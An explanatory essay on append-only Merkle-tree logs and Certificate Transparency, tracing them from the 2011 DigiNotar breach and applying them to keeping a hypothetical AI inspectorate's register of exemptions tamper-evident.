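# Append-only verifiable logs and the accountability of AI oversight bodies

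## The problem of trusting an authority's own records

An append-only verifiable log is a public list of records. Anyone can see new entries, and nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. A reader who saved a short fingerprint of the list last month can check that this month's list still contains everything last month's did. Engineers have used such logs since 2013 to expose companies that wrongly vouch for the identity of websites, and some encrypted messaging services keep similar logs of their users' keys. In principle, the same design could constrain a public body that works partly in secret, such as one that inspects AI developers and exempts some of them from rules.

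The idea took shape after a break-in at a Dutch company, DigiNotar, in the summer of 2011.

### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser opens a secure web page, it has to establish that it is connected to the site in the address bar and not to somebody intercepting the connection. The site therefore presents a certificate, a small digital file that ties an encryption key to a domain name. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have decided to trust, and the browser checks the signature automatically. Laurie points out in *Certificate Transparency* that there are several hundred of these authorities and that any of them can vouch for any domain name. DigiNotar, for example, could vouch for Google's domain even if Google had not asked it to.

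The fullest account of the DigiNotar breach is *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated it for DigiNotar and the Dutch government. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates and warned that the count was incomplete. On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired an automated test that had stopped working, and the test found certificates with no match in the back office's records. The company revoked the ones it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed the matter was closed. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar had not told its customers or the government straight away, nor had it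 told the browser makers.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com. An attacker diverted traffic from people in Iran to an impostor site, which their browsers accepted as Google's because of this certificate. The attacker could then collect passwords and read mail. Fox-IT measured the scale from the logs of DigiNotar's status server, which browsers query to learn whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Queries about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of the queries came from Iran. The server answered "good" 654,313 times. It had no record of the certificate, but under the technical standard of the time, "good" was the normal answer for an unrecognised serial number, according to an interim report by Fox-IT's chief executive, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011).

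The fraud was discovered by luck. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Most other sites had no such protection. The certificate had existed for roughly the two months given in the title of Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011), though Fox-IT's data put the start of mass use later, on 4 August. Google could not have found the certificate itself. No public list of issued certificates existed, and nobody outside an authority could see what it was issuing (Zeltser, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, 2026).

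Even investigators with access to DigiNotar's systems could not fully rely on its logs, because the logging software ran on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found more false certificates in the log files than in the certificate database, and concluded that the intruder had deleted database records. On one server, the log stopped a few hours after the intruder had issued 198 false certificates, and the next log file began six and a half hours later. On another, logging was off for eight hours during the night of 2 July. The serial number of the false Google certificate survived only in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered. Suspicious entries in these logs were some evidence of wrongdoing, but Fox-IT stated explicitly that their absence did not show that no unauthorised act had taken place.

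That uncertainty put DigiNotar out of business. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives several reasons why the maker of the Firefox browser ended all trust in the company, one of which was that Mozilla could not know how many false certificates existed or which sites they targeted. The Dutch government had at first asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, because it believed the intruder had not touched them. It withdrew that assessment after an audit. Fox-IT never found a certificate from the government branch that it could call false, but it did find two serial numbers there that it could not explain, and these were enough to change the government's position. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. According to Laurie, among other consequences, the Dutch for a time could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically.

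An Indian certificate authority, eMudhra, faced a similar danger in October 2026, when a researcher disclosed that outsiders could obtain the private keys for eight of its intermediate certificates. Attackers with those keys could have forged certificates on DigiNotar's scale. Google and Mozilla blocked the eight intermediates within hours. By then, public logs of certificates existed, and Chrome refused any certificate that was not in them. The logs contained no certificates issued under the eight intermediates before the block, so, as Zeltser reports, attackers could not have used forged ones against Chrome. Searching the logs was enough to determine this part of the harm, whereas a year of forensic work at DigiNotar could not establish the scope of the harm there.

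### An overseer with secrets

Most of this applies beyond certificates. Any authority that keeps the only record of its own acts puts outsiders in the position Mozilla was in in 2011, even without an intruder, because its staff already have the access that the intruder had to steal. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems built on logs, cites Horizon, the British Post Office accounting software involved in one of the country's largest miscarriages of justice. Operators of such systems know about the recorded errors and the people they accuse do not, so the operators can manage disclosure to their own advantage. Hicks also mentions the British office that audits police requests for telecommunications data by visiting a limited number of the offices concerned. Its inspectors depend a good deal on the records those offices keep.

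Suppose that several governments set up an inspectorate for AI. Its inspectors visit developers, examine their models and security, and write findings. It can also grant exemptions. For example, a developer can apply to exceed a legal limit on the size of a training run, and the inspectorate may allow this for six months under conditions. The inspectorate keeps a register of visits, findings and exemptions. Most of the register is justifiably secret because the findings describe trade secrets and unfixed security holes. Researchers in privacy technology have already named the difficulty such an inspectorate would face.

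Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, study arrangements that settle in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. They start from two obstacles to sharing sensitive information. The recipient can copy and reuse it, and it is often hard to share one fact without revealing others, as when a driving licence shown to prove a person's age also reveals an address. The usual remedy for both is a trusted third party, such as the inspectorate, that sees everything and passes on only the answer. But this creates what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. The third party knows more than anyone else and could misuse what it knows, so somebody must oversee it in turn. A second inspectorate set up to oversee the first would need oversight for the same reason.

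Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, extend the argument to AI and are fairly hopeful about it. They argue that, with the right cryptography, an outside auditor could run an agreed test on secret data, learn only the result, and obtain proof that the test ran correctly. No overseer would then need to see everything. This works well where oversight consists of a computation the parties can specify beforehand, such as a search for patterns of fraud. It helps less when people must judge, after a visit, whether a developer's safeguards are good enough to justify an exemption. For such decisions, it is realistic to make the more modest demand that the inspectorate be unable to change its account later of what it decided and when.

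### Five ways to falsify a record

An authority can change its story in several ways, and they differ in how easily an outsider can catch them. In the inspectorate's case they would look like this:

- Altering an entry. An exemption covered one training run. After an accident during another run, an official edits the register so that the exemption covers both.
- Deleting an entry. The official removes the exemption, and the inspectorate denies having granted it.
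- Backdating. A developer breaks the limit in May. In June the inspectorate writes an exemption and dates it April.
- Omission. A senior official grants the exemption over the telephone and nobody enters it.
- Showing a split view. The inspectorate produces a register with the exemption in it for a court, and one without it for a parliamentary committee.

DigiNotar's records suffered from most of these problems, or were open to them. Fox-IT established that records had been deleted. It also found omissions, since the company could produce almost no records of when its staff had used the smartcards that activated its signing keys. Fox-IT thought it possible that the certificate software could issue a new certificate with the same serial number and validity dates as an old one. If so, the dates on a certificate did not prove when DigiNotar's servers had made it. Nobody reported a split view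 at DigiNotar, but Laurie raises the danger for the internet's domain name system, where an attacker can show one set of records to the victims and another to whoever comes to check.

Alteration and deletion are the easiest to expose, because somebody may have kept a copy of the original. An old copy can also expose backdating, if it was made after the claimed date and lacks the entry. Even a careful reader working alone can miss a split view, since each version may be internally consistent. Omission is the hardest to expose because no earlier copy of the entry exists. Hicks concludes that once a log's cryptography is sound, the remaining threat in the logging itself is control over what enters the log.

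### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Keeping full copies of a register is expensive, and outsiders cannot copy a secret register at all. Three cryptographic tools make full copies unnecessary.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Designers build these functions so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. A reader who has stored only the hash of a register can therefore check whether a register produced later is the same one. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes, for certificate logs.

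A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a string from a text. Anyone can check this string with the public key, but nobody can produce it without the private key. If the inspectorate signs a statement and later denies it, a reader can show the signature to a third party. The signature is not evidence that the statement is true, or that the right person was using the key. Browsers accepted DigiNotar's false certificates because they carried genuine DigiNotar signatures.

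An authority can use a commitment to bind itself publicly to a text without revealing it. The simplest method is to publish the text's hash, but if the text is short or predictable, an outsider can hash every likely candidate ("granted", "refused") and see which one matches. So the authority instead publishes H(*r*, *m*), the hash of the text *m* together with a long random number *r*. Later it can reveal *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A log might use such commitments to hold secret orders.

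### Who does the checking

A log divides among several parties the work that DigiNotar did alone. The issuer is the authority whose acts are recorded, here the inspectorate. The log operator, which may be the issuer or somebody else, runs the log and periodically signs and dates a fingerprint of the whole log. This fingerprint is called a tree head because the operator computes it from a tree of hashes, or Merkle tree. A monitor reads every entry and looks for ones that should not be there, as Google would have looked for certificates in its own name. A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only if the log it describes extends the log described by the last tree head the witness signed. Readers are everyone else who relies on the log, including a browser checking a single certificate and a court asking about a single exemption. Nobody has to trust the log operator to be honest,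 which Laurie considers the main advantage over schemes that address the problem of trusting one set of parties by adding another that must also be trusted.

Certificate Transparency logs are more accurately described as tamper-evident than as "tamper-proof", the word the project's website uses. A log operator controls its own disks and can overwrite any entry, but the altered log will no longer match the fingerprints that other people already hold. Trask and colleagues use the wax seal on a letter as an analogy for verification. It suits a log well, because a seal shows whether a letter has been opened but doesn't prevent anyone from opening it.

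Detecting a wrong similarly falls short of preventing it. *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011), the first proposal for certificate logs, appeared less than three months after the Iranian user's warning. Its stated goal was that no authority should be able to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge, a much weaker requirement than the owner's consent. Laurie and colleagues wrote in the later specification that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". If DigiNotar's certificates had gone into a public log in July 2011, the intruder could still have made the one for Google. But if Google was watching the log, it might have seen the certificate more than three weeks before the mass interception began.

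Detection on that timetable is useful only if somebody can act on it. Browser makers had that power over DigiNotar and put it out of business within weeks. They have no such power over an inspectorate, so a court, a parliament or the founding governments would need it. Publishing records is a poor substitute for such a body. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after the government replaced formal audits with a duty to publish datasets.

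## How a log proves that its past is unchanged

A log is append-only if each later version begins with the whole of every earlier version. Suppose the inspectorate's register held six entries in March and holds eight in June. The first six entries in June must then be the March entries, unchanged and in the same order, with the two new entries after them.

Outsiders cannot see the operator's disks, so they need a version of this property that they can test. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) defines one, called historical consistency. A reader holds fingerprints of the log at two sizes, and the operator gives the reader a proof that the two are consistent. Once the reader has verified that proof, the operator cannot prove to them that an entry had one text in the smaller log and a different text in the larger one.

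A single hash of the whole register would expose any change, but a reader needs a full copy to check it. Ralph Merkle described a better structure, the Merkle tree, in his 1979 doctoral thesis (Cox, 2019, *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*). With a Merkle tree, a reader can check one entry, or the whole history, using a handful of hashes.

### A tree of eight entries

Under the rules that Laurie and colleagues set for certificate logs, the operator hashes each entry separately, so eight entries give eight hashes, h1 to h8. The operator then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78, where the digits show which entries each hash covers. Another round gives h1234 and h5678, and a last one gives a single hash, the root, written R8 here.

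```
                     R8
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Any change to entry 3 changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and R8. The operator adds the date and the number of entries to the root and signs the result, which is the tree head.

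Before hashing an entry, the operator puts a byte with the value zero in front of it. Before hashing a pair, it puts a byte with the value one in front:

- h3 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 3)
- h34 = H(0x01 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)

The sign ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. The prefixes distinguish the hash of an entry from the hash of a pair of hashes. Without them, an operator could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The 64-byte string h1 ‖ h2, logged as an entry, would hash to h12. A log of four such strings would therefore have the same root as the genuine log of eight entries, so the root would not identify a single history.

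The number of entries in a log is rarely a power of two, so the operator splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length and treats each part as a tree of its own. Six entries split into four and two, so the March root was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56). The shape of the tree depends only on the number of entries, so a reader can work it out from the size in the tree head. Once a block of four entries is full, its hash stays the same in every later tree.

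### Proving that one entry is in the log

A court wants to know whether entry 3, an exemption, is really in the inspectorate's register. It has the text of the exemption and the June tree head, which contains R8. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and the court does the rest:

1. It hashes the text with the zero prefix and gets h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 and gets h34.
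3. It combines h12 with h34 and gets h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with R8.

If the two match, the exemption is entry 3. An operator that had handed over an altered exemption could supply hashes leading to the same R8 only by finding two inputs with the same hash. The court sees the other seven entries only as hashes. One of these, h4, is the hash of a single neighbouring entry, so if that entry is secret and easy to guess, the register should hold a commitment to it instead of the text.

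### Proving that nothing old has changed

A parliamentary committee saved the tree head in March, when the log had six entries, and now receives the June tree head. It has no copy of the register and doesn't need one. The operator sends a consistency proof, which again consists of three hashes: h56, h78 and h1234.

1. The committee combines h1234 with h56. The result must equal R6, the root it saved in March.
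2. It combines h56 with h78 and gets h5678.
3. It combines h1234 with h5678. The result must equal R8, the root in the new tree head.

The proof works because both calculations use h1234 and h56. Suppose that in May an official widened the exemption in entry 3 and recomputed the tree, so that the June root covers the altered text. To pass the first step, the operator has to send the original h1234, since no other value leads to R6. But the original h1234 does not lead to the June root, so the third step fails. If the operator sends the altered h1234 instead, the first step fails.

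After a successful check, the committee can throw away the March tree head and keep only the June one. Each later check covers everything before it, so a reader who repeats this for thirty years needs to store only the latest tree head. Crosby and Wallach point out that consistency proofs do not need signatures, because a reader can verify them by checking the hashes. The operator signs only the tree heads, so it cannot later disown them.

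### What the proofs cost

Doubling the size of a log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and 30 for a log of a billion, because doubling one entry 30 times gives just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size can take one more hash, but it is still under a kilobyte.

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype that showed an untrusted operator could run such a system at scale. They collected four million log messages from 13 of their department's servers and fed them into the prototype 20 times, making 80 million entries. The proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged 3,100 bytes, partly because it included 20 bytes of searchable labels with each hash. Storing the tree added 13.6 gigabytes to the 14 gigabytes of messages. On a single processor core, the prototype added 1,750 entries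 a second and spent 83% of its time on signatures. Laurie and colleagues describe the tree in certificate logs as essentially the same, except in how it handles trees that are not full.

The proofs can expose tampering only if somebody asks for them. If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular tree head, it can alter whatever that tree head covers. Crosby and Wallach therefore count the work of checking as part of the work of running any such log, though they note that random checks are very likely to detect repeated tampering.

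### Other ways to keep a record

A simpler design, the hash chain, offers the same evidence. The operator hashes each new entry together with the previous fingerprint, so a change to any entry alters every fingerprint after it. However, to connect an old entry to today's fingerprint, a reader must work through every entry in between. In a log of 80 million entries, that means about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Earlier researchers had tried to reduce this work by adding links that skip many entries, but according to Crosby and Wallach, a new reader still had to receive the entire log to check that the links agreed with one another. Readers without the resources to do this have to trust someone else to check the log.

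That rules out the chain for certificates, but not for an inspectorate. An inspectorate that makes 200 decisions a year would have 2,000 entries after ten years, and their hashes would take up 64 kilobytes. Any newspaper could check the whole chain on a laptop. The tree is more convenient for a court that needs to check only one exemption, but its efficiency is not a strong reason to choose it for so small a register.

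Readers of a database with access controls must instead trust the administrators who decide who may write, change and delete records, as well as the software and its defences against intruders. Those defences failed to protect DigiNotar's logs. Some companies sell storage appliances that accept new records and refuse changes, but their security "depends on correct operation", as Crosby and Wallach wrote in their talk slides, and outsiders cannot test that. Access controls have the advantage that they can stop an unauthorised change before it happens, so it would be sensible for an operator to use them underneath a log.

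On a blockchain, many computers hold the same list and follow common rules for agreeing on each addition. No single operator can rewrite the list, but readers must trust that enough of the participants follow the rules. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) combine a blockchain with a log server. They assume that the blockchain validates transactions honestly and never alters an accepted one, while the log server may show different versions of its log to different readers. Both the server and its clients therefore post statements about the log to the blockchain. Holding such statements seems a more useful role for a blockchain in oversight than holding the register itself. An inspectorate is the only body entitled to write in its own register, so it doesn't need many computers to agree on each entry, but it could still benefit from publishing its tree heads somewhere it does not control.

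### What the proofs leave open

A register full of false statements can pass every check described so far. If the inspectorate records a visit that never took place, the proofs show that it recorded the visit and has not changed the record since. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an entry behaves correctly at that moment, and they acknowledge that a malicious submitter could insert garbage. Certificate logs accept only certificates whose signatures lead back to an authority on the log's list, which keeps out spam and makes it possible to identify who is responsible for a false certificate. But the false certificates from DigiNotar would have passed this check because their signatures were genuine.

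The proofs also cannot reveal an exemption that an official granted by telephone and never entered. Crosby and Wallach offer a narrower kind of completeness. In an extension of their tree, the operator marks certain entries, such as all exemptions, and every hash above them. A reader who asks for all exemptions receives them along with the unmarked hashes that cover the rest of the log, and can confirm that the operator has left out no marked entry. Committees would find this useful, since a plain inclusion proof shows that an entry is present, but no equally short proof shows that there are no others like it. The operator can also use this technique to delete entries by agreement, for example when a privacy law requires it, and prove that it deleted only those. Certificate logs have neither feature. With either feature, completeness extends only to entries that somebody logged and marked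 correctly.

The proofs also do not rule out a split view, in which an operator keeps two different logs and gives the court valid proofs from one and the committee valid proofs from the other. Cox notes that the operator would have to keep up the deception forever, because each reader keeps requiring the log to be consistent with what it saw before.

### If the cryptography fails

The proofs assume that nobody can find two texts with the same hash and that nobody can forge the operator's signature, but neither assumption is permanent. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used the hash function SHA-1 and the signature scheme DSA with 1,024-bit keys. Researchers produced two different texts with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, and cryptographers now advise against DSA. Cox expects that SHA-256, the hash function in today's certificate logs, will eventually fail too. An inspectorate's decisions may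 matter in court thirty years later, so its log should be able to remain verifiable after both of its algorithms fail.

A broken hash function would let the operator falsify past entries. The inspectorate could draft a narrow exemption and a broad one with the same hash, log the narrow one, and years later produce the broad one with a valid inclusion proof. Saved tree heads and their signatures would not reveal the swap, because both texts would give the same root. Only a full copy of the register would expose it. The 2017 attack on SHA-1 required the attacker to prepare both texts together, so an attack of that kind would endanger new entries but not existing ones. An attack that could find a second text to match an existing hash would endanger every entry in the log.

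If the signature scheme breaks, the history is safe, but anyone can forge tree heads. An intruder who intercepts a reader's connection could present an invented log under the operator's name, and the operator could disown a genuine tree head by claiming that somebody else forged it. A committee that saved its own copy of the March root could still confirm that nothing had changed, because the consistency check uses only hashes. But it would have trouble convincing a judge that the root came from the inspectorate.

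This has recently become a practical concern. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that both had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The statement names no algorithm and mentions neither hash functions nor signatures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) adds that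 the government had not identified the affected standards either, or said whether the findings weaken or completely break them.

Outside experts have tried to fill the gap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the NSA asked operators to list their uses of certain elliptic curves, the mathematical structures behind many signature schemes. He infers that the 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives and the list would look much the same without any new attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken, but Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports Schneier's caution that cryptographers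 use "broken" in a special sense. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces a post by Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advising people to assume that RSA, the other common signature scheme, is affected as well.

On present evidence, the danger is to logs' signatures and not to their recorded history. The 2013 specification requires log operators to sign with either P-256 or RSA. If Valsorda is right, tree heads signed with P-256 are or soon will be forgeable, and if the wider warning is right, the same is true of those signed with RSA. None of these guesses involves a weakness in the hash function, SHA-256. That officials haven't mentioned hash functions is weak reassurance, though, because they have named no algorithms at all.

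### Renewing a log in time

To replace the signature, the operator signs the current root with a new key under a stronger scheme, and any witnesses do the same. This takes little work because the root depends on every entry, so a single new signature covers the whole history. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's planned move to post-quantum signatures. Where these are not yet available, Valsorda suggests longer RSA keys or a larger elliptic curve as a stopgap. He also warns that the new signatures protect nobody until readers stop trusting the old keys. A reader whose software still accepted P-256 tree heads could be deceived by a forged one.

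Old tree heads that may be needed as evidence require separate protection, because once signatures under the old scheme can be forged, a judge can no longer tell whether one dates from before the scheme was broken. The operator can enter its past tree heads in the log as ordinary entries, so that the new signature covers them too. A dishonest operator would leave out the ones that incriminate it, so readers who hold such a tree head should get an independent party to timestamp it while the old scheme is still secure.

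To replace the hash function, the operator must build a second tree over all the entries with the new function and publish both roots together. For a billion entries, this takes about two billion hash computations. Hashing only the old root with the new function is not enough, because if the old function fails, the operator can still swap an entry without changing the root. A consistency proof cannot link the two trees, because they have no hashes in common. Instead, an outsider with a full copy of the log has to rebuild both trees and confirm that they cover the same entries in the same order. This has to happen before the old function breaks, because after that the old root no longer proves which entries were in the log. *Polymorphic Merkle Logs*, a recent design, would let an operator change hash algorithms within a single log and avoid splitting the record in two.

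Certificate logs can largely avoid the problem, because certificates expire and an operator can close an old log and start another. An inspectorate's exemptions stay important for longer. Its register would also consist partly of commitments, which are themselves hashes, and building a new tree over them would not strengthen the link between each commitment and its secret text. The inspectorate would have to publish a new commitment to every secret text under the new function. When it later opened a record, readers would check the text against both commitments. A text changed during the renewal would fail the check against the old commitment, and a text forged later by exploiting the broken function would fail the check against the new one.

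The new schemes may need replacing too. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers that no production system was using (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic, 2026). The two companies now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. A log's operator might get no more notice than that.

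## Certificate Transparency and the rule that unlogged items are refused

A log can expose only what somebody enters in it, and an authority that has issued a false certificate has a strong incentive to keep it out. Under Certificate Transparency, browsers therefore refuse any certificate that lacks evidence that the authority sent it to public logs, so an attacker can do little with an unlogged one. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a revision of the specification, the IETF (the internet's main standards body) states the aim of making authorities log every certificate they issue by having browsers refuse unlogged ones.

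### How a certificate gets its timestamps

The evidence is a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), in which a log operator promises to add a certificate to its log within a fixed time. The certificate usually contains its timestamps, so the certificate authority cannot finish it without them, but log operators cannot sign timestamps for a certificate they have not seen. Authorities therefore make a draft first, and the operators sign timestamps for that.

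Suppose a bakery has asked for a certificate and has shown that it controls its domain name. Andrew Ayer, who runs a company that monitors the logs, describes what happens next in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

1. The authority creates and signs a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
2. It submits the precertificate to several logs.
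3. The operator of each log returns a signed timestamp.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the bakery.
5. When a customer opens the bakery's site, the browser checks that the certificate has enough timestamps from logs the browser recognises. If it doesn't, the customer sees an error page.

A precertificate contains an extension added to make browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to run a website. But under *Precertificate Profile*, a section of the industry's common rules, the signature on a precertificate is a binding commitment, and anyone may treat it as evidence that the matching certificate exists. If an authority's precertificate for google.com appeared in a log, the authority could not excuse itself by saying that it had never made the final certificate.

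The timestamp is only a promise because the operator may not have added the certificate to the log yet. Operators of busy logs add submissions in batches, and the merge delay is the longest they may take. For logs that follow the 2013 specification, RFC 6962, Apple and Google both allow up to 24 hours. During that time a certificate can work in every browser while no monitor can see it. A day's delay would have made little difference at DigiNotar, where more than three weeks passed between the issuing of the false Google certificate and its mass use, but an attacker who wanted one person's password could finish well within a day.

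The bakery doesn't need to know about any of this. Some web servers can send the timestamps separately when a browser connects, but most can't, so authorities embed them in the certificate.

### What browsers require

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires a certificate valid for 180 days or less to have embedded timestamps from two different logs, and one valid for longer to have them from three. In both cases, at least two of the logs must have different operators, and at least one must be in good standing when the browser checks. The others may be logs that Google has since retired, provided their timestamps predate the retirement. Without this allowance, the failure of one log could disable millions of working websites.

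The requirement for three timestamps will soon matter little because certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that authorities and browser makers agree on, cut the maximum lifetime of a new certificate to 200 days in March 2026. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027, when two timestamps will become enough for any new certificate, and to 47 days in March 2029.

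Chrome has refused most unlogged certificates since 2018. Firefox followed in February 2025 with version 135, which began requiring what amounts to two timestamps, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Android has the same numerical rules as Chrome. Ayer notes that Firefox and Microsoft's Edge use Chrome's list of recognised logs, while Apple keeps its own. So in practice, Google and Apple decide which logs count.

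Few organisations run Certificate Transparency logs. In 2023 Chrome accepted logs from six operators, according to *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), an essay on the blog Educated Guesswork by Eric Rescorla, who edited the current standard for encrypted web connections. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) named eight: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. In April 2022 Google dropped its rule that one timestamp come from a Google log and instead required timestamps from logs run by two operators, according to *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022).

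Five of the eight operators also issue certificates. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires operators to be independent of one another, but an authority may count its own log as one of the two. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the timestamps in new certificates each day and found that DigiCert and Sectigo each relied on their own logs and Google's. To issue a certificate secretly, one of these authorities would need only one outside operator to cheat with it, although the rule appears to require two.

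### Why authorities comply

Certificate authorities gained little from logging. As Rescorla points out, an authority that logs its certificates does not make its customers safer, because an attacker can try to get a false certificate from any other authority. Logging mainly makes the authority's mistakes easier to find. Google could compel authorities to log only by threatening to have Chrome refuse unlogged certificates, and the threat was credible only if few websites would break. If Chrome had rejected a large part of the web, its users would have moved to another browser.

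Google made logging easy for certificate authorities before requiring it. Authorities did not have to run their own logs, because other organisations could run them. Log operators returned timestamps immediately, so customers did not have to wait for certificates. Websites did not have to change anything. Once most authorities were logging their certificates, Chrome could refuse certificates from the rest.

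In December 2025 Ayer found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers refused. None was trying to avoid logging. Log operators open new logs twice a year, each for certificates that expire within a certain period. These authorities had used new logs that not every browser recognised yet. Google had listed two of its own logs late because somebody set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one, and two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list. One authority, Cybertrust Japan, made a separate error when it left out part of each timestamp while copying it, which invalidated the signature.

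The browsers enforced the rule without investigating or making allowance for good intentions. Even so, only five of the 16 authorities had fixed their systems a week after Ayer first published his findings. A refused certificate harms the website first, and it seems to affect the authority mainly through complaints from customers.

Authorities that break an ordinary industry rule must publish an incident report and answer questions, and the failure must be noted in their next audit. Ayer did not expect such reports here, because logging was not an ordinary rule. Under Google's policy, issuing a certificate without enough timestamps is explicitly not misissuance, but Chrome won't accept the certificate.

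*The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* (Ristic, June 2026) points out that the CA/Browser Forum's baseline requirements mention precertificates but never oblige certificate authorities to log anything. Version 2.2.8 of the requirements, which took effect two days before the article appeared, supports this. It lists every ballot since 2011. Three have titles that mention precertificates, and none introduces a duty to log. The section that defines precertificates says that an authority "can" submit one to a log. Even a duty to log would have depended on browsers, because the requirements state that they bind authorities only once makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them.

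Google has since made logging a condition of remaining on Chrome's list of trusted authorities. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities, from 15 June 2026, to enter every precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before issuing the matching certificate. Before that date, the policy only recommended logging, within 24 hours. Chrome already refused unlogged certificates, but an authority that skips the log now also risks its place on the list.

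The new rule leaves a gap because it covers precertificates, which an authority needs only if it wants to embed timestamps. Logging the final certificate remains a recommendation. Read literally, the policy does not forbid an authority to issue a certificate with no precertificate and no log entry, although Chrome would refuse to accept it. DigiCert interprets the policy more strictly. It has logged all its public certificates since 1 June and no longer lets customers opt out because, it says, Chrome requires authorities to log final certificates too. That overstates the policy, but the outcome is better than the policy requires. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* confirms that Let's Encrypt, which Ristic describes as the largest authority, also logs everything it issues.

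Other software may still accept a certificate that browsers refuse. Ristic points out that mail servers, and most programs that connect to one another over the internet, ignore timestamps. An attacker could therefore use an unlogged certificate to intercept mail between two companies. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without a fresh list of logs, because old copies would otherwise reject valid certificates with timestamps from newer logs.

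### Faster and cheaper logs

The design of the logs has also changed. The operator of an RFC 6962 log answers each request from a database. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, as the number of certificates grew into the billions, monitors that tried to read everything overloaded these databases, and operators began to limit the monitors. In the newer static design, the operator publishes the log as ordinary files of 256 entries each. Any web host can store and deliver these files, so serving the log costs the operator much less. Authorities submit certificates the same way as before.

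The static design also makes the timestamp more informative, because it includes the entry's position in the log. The operator therefore has to assign a position before signing. DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome would allow these logs a merge delay of at most one minute, compared with 24 hours for the old ones. The timestamp is still partly a promise because, as Matthew McPherrin pointed out in reply, an operator could assign a position and sign the timestamp before publishing the entry. The developers of Sunlight, the software that Let's Encrypt uses, designed it to publish entries first so that a log could never miss the deadline.

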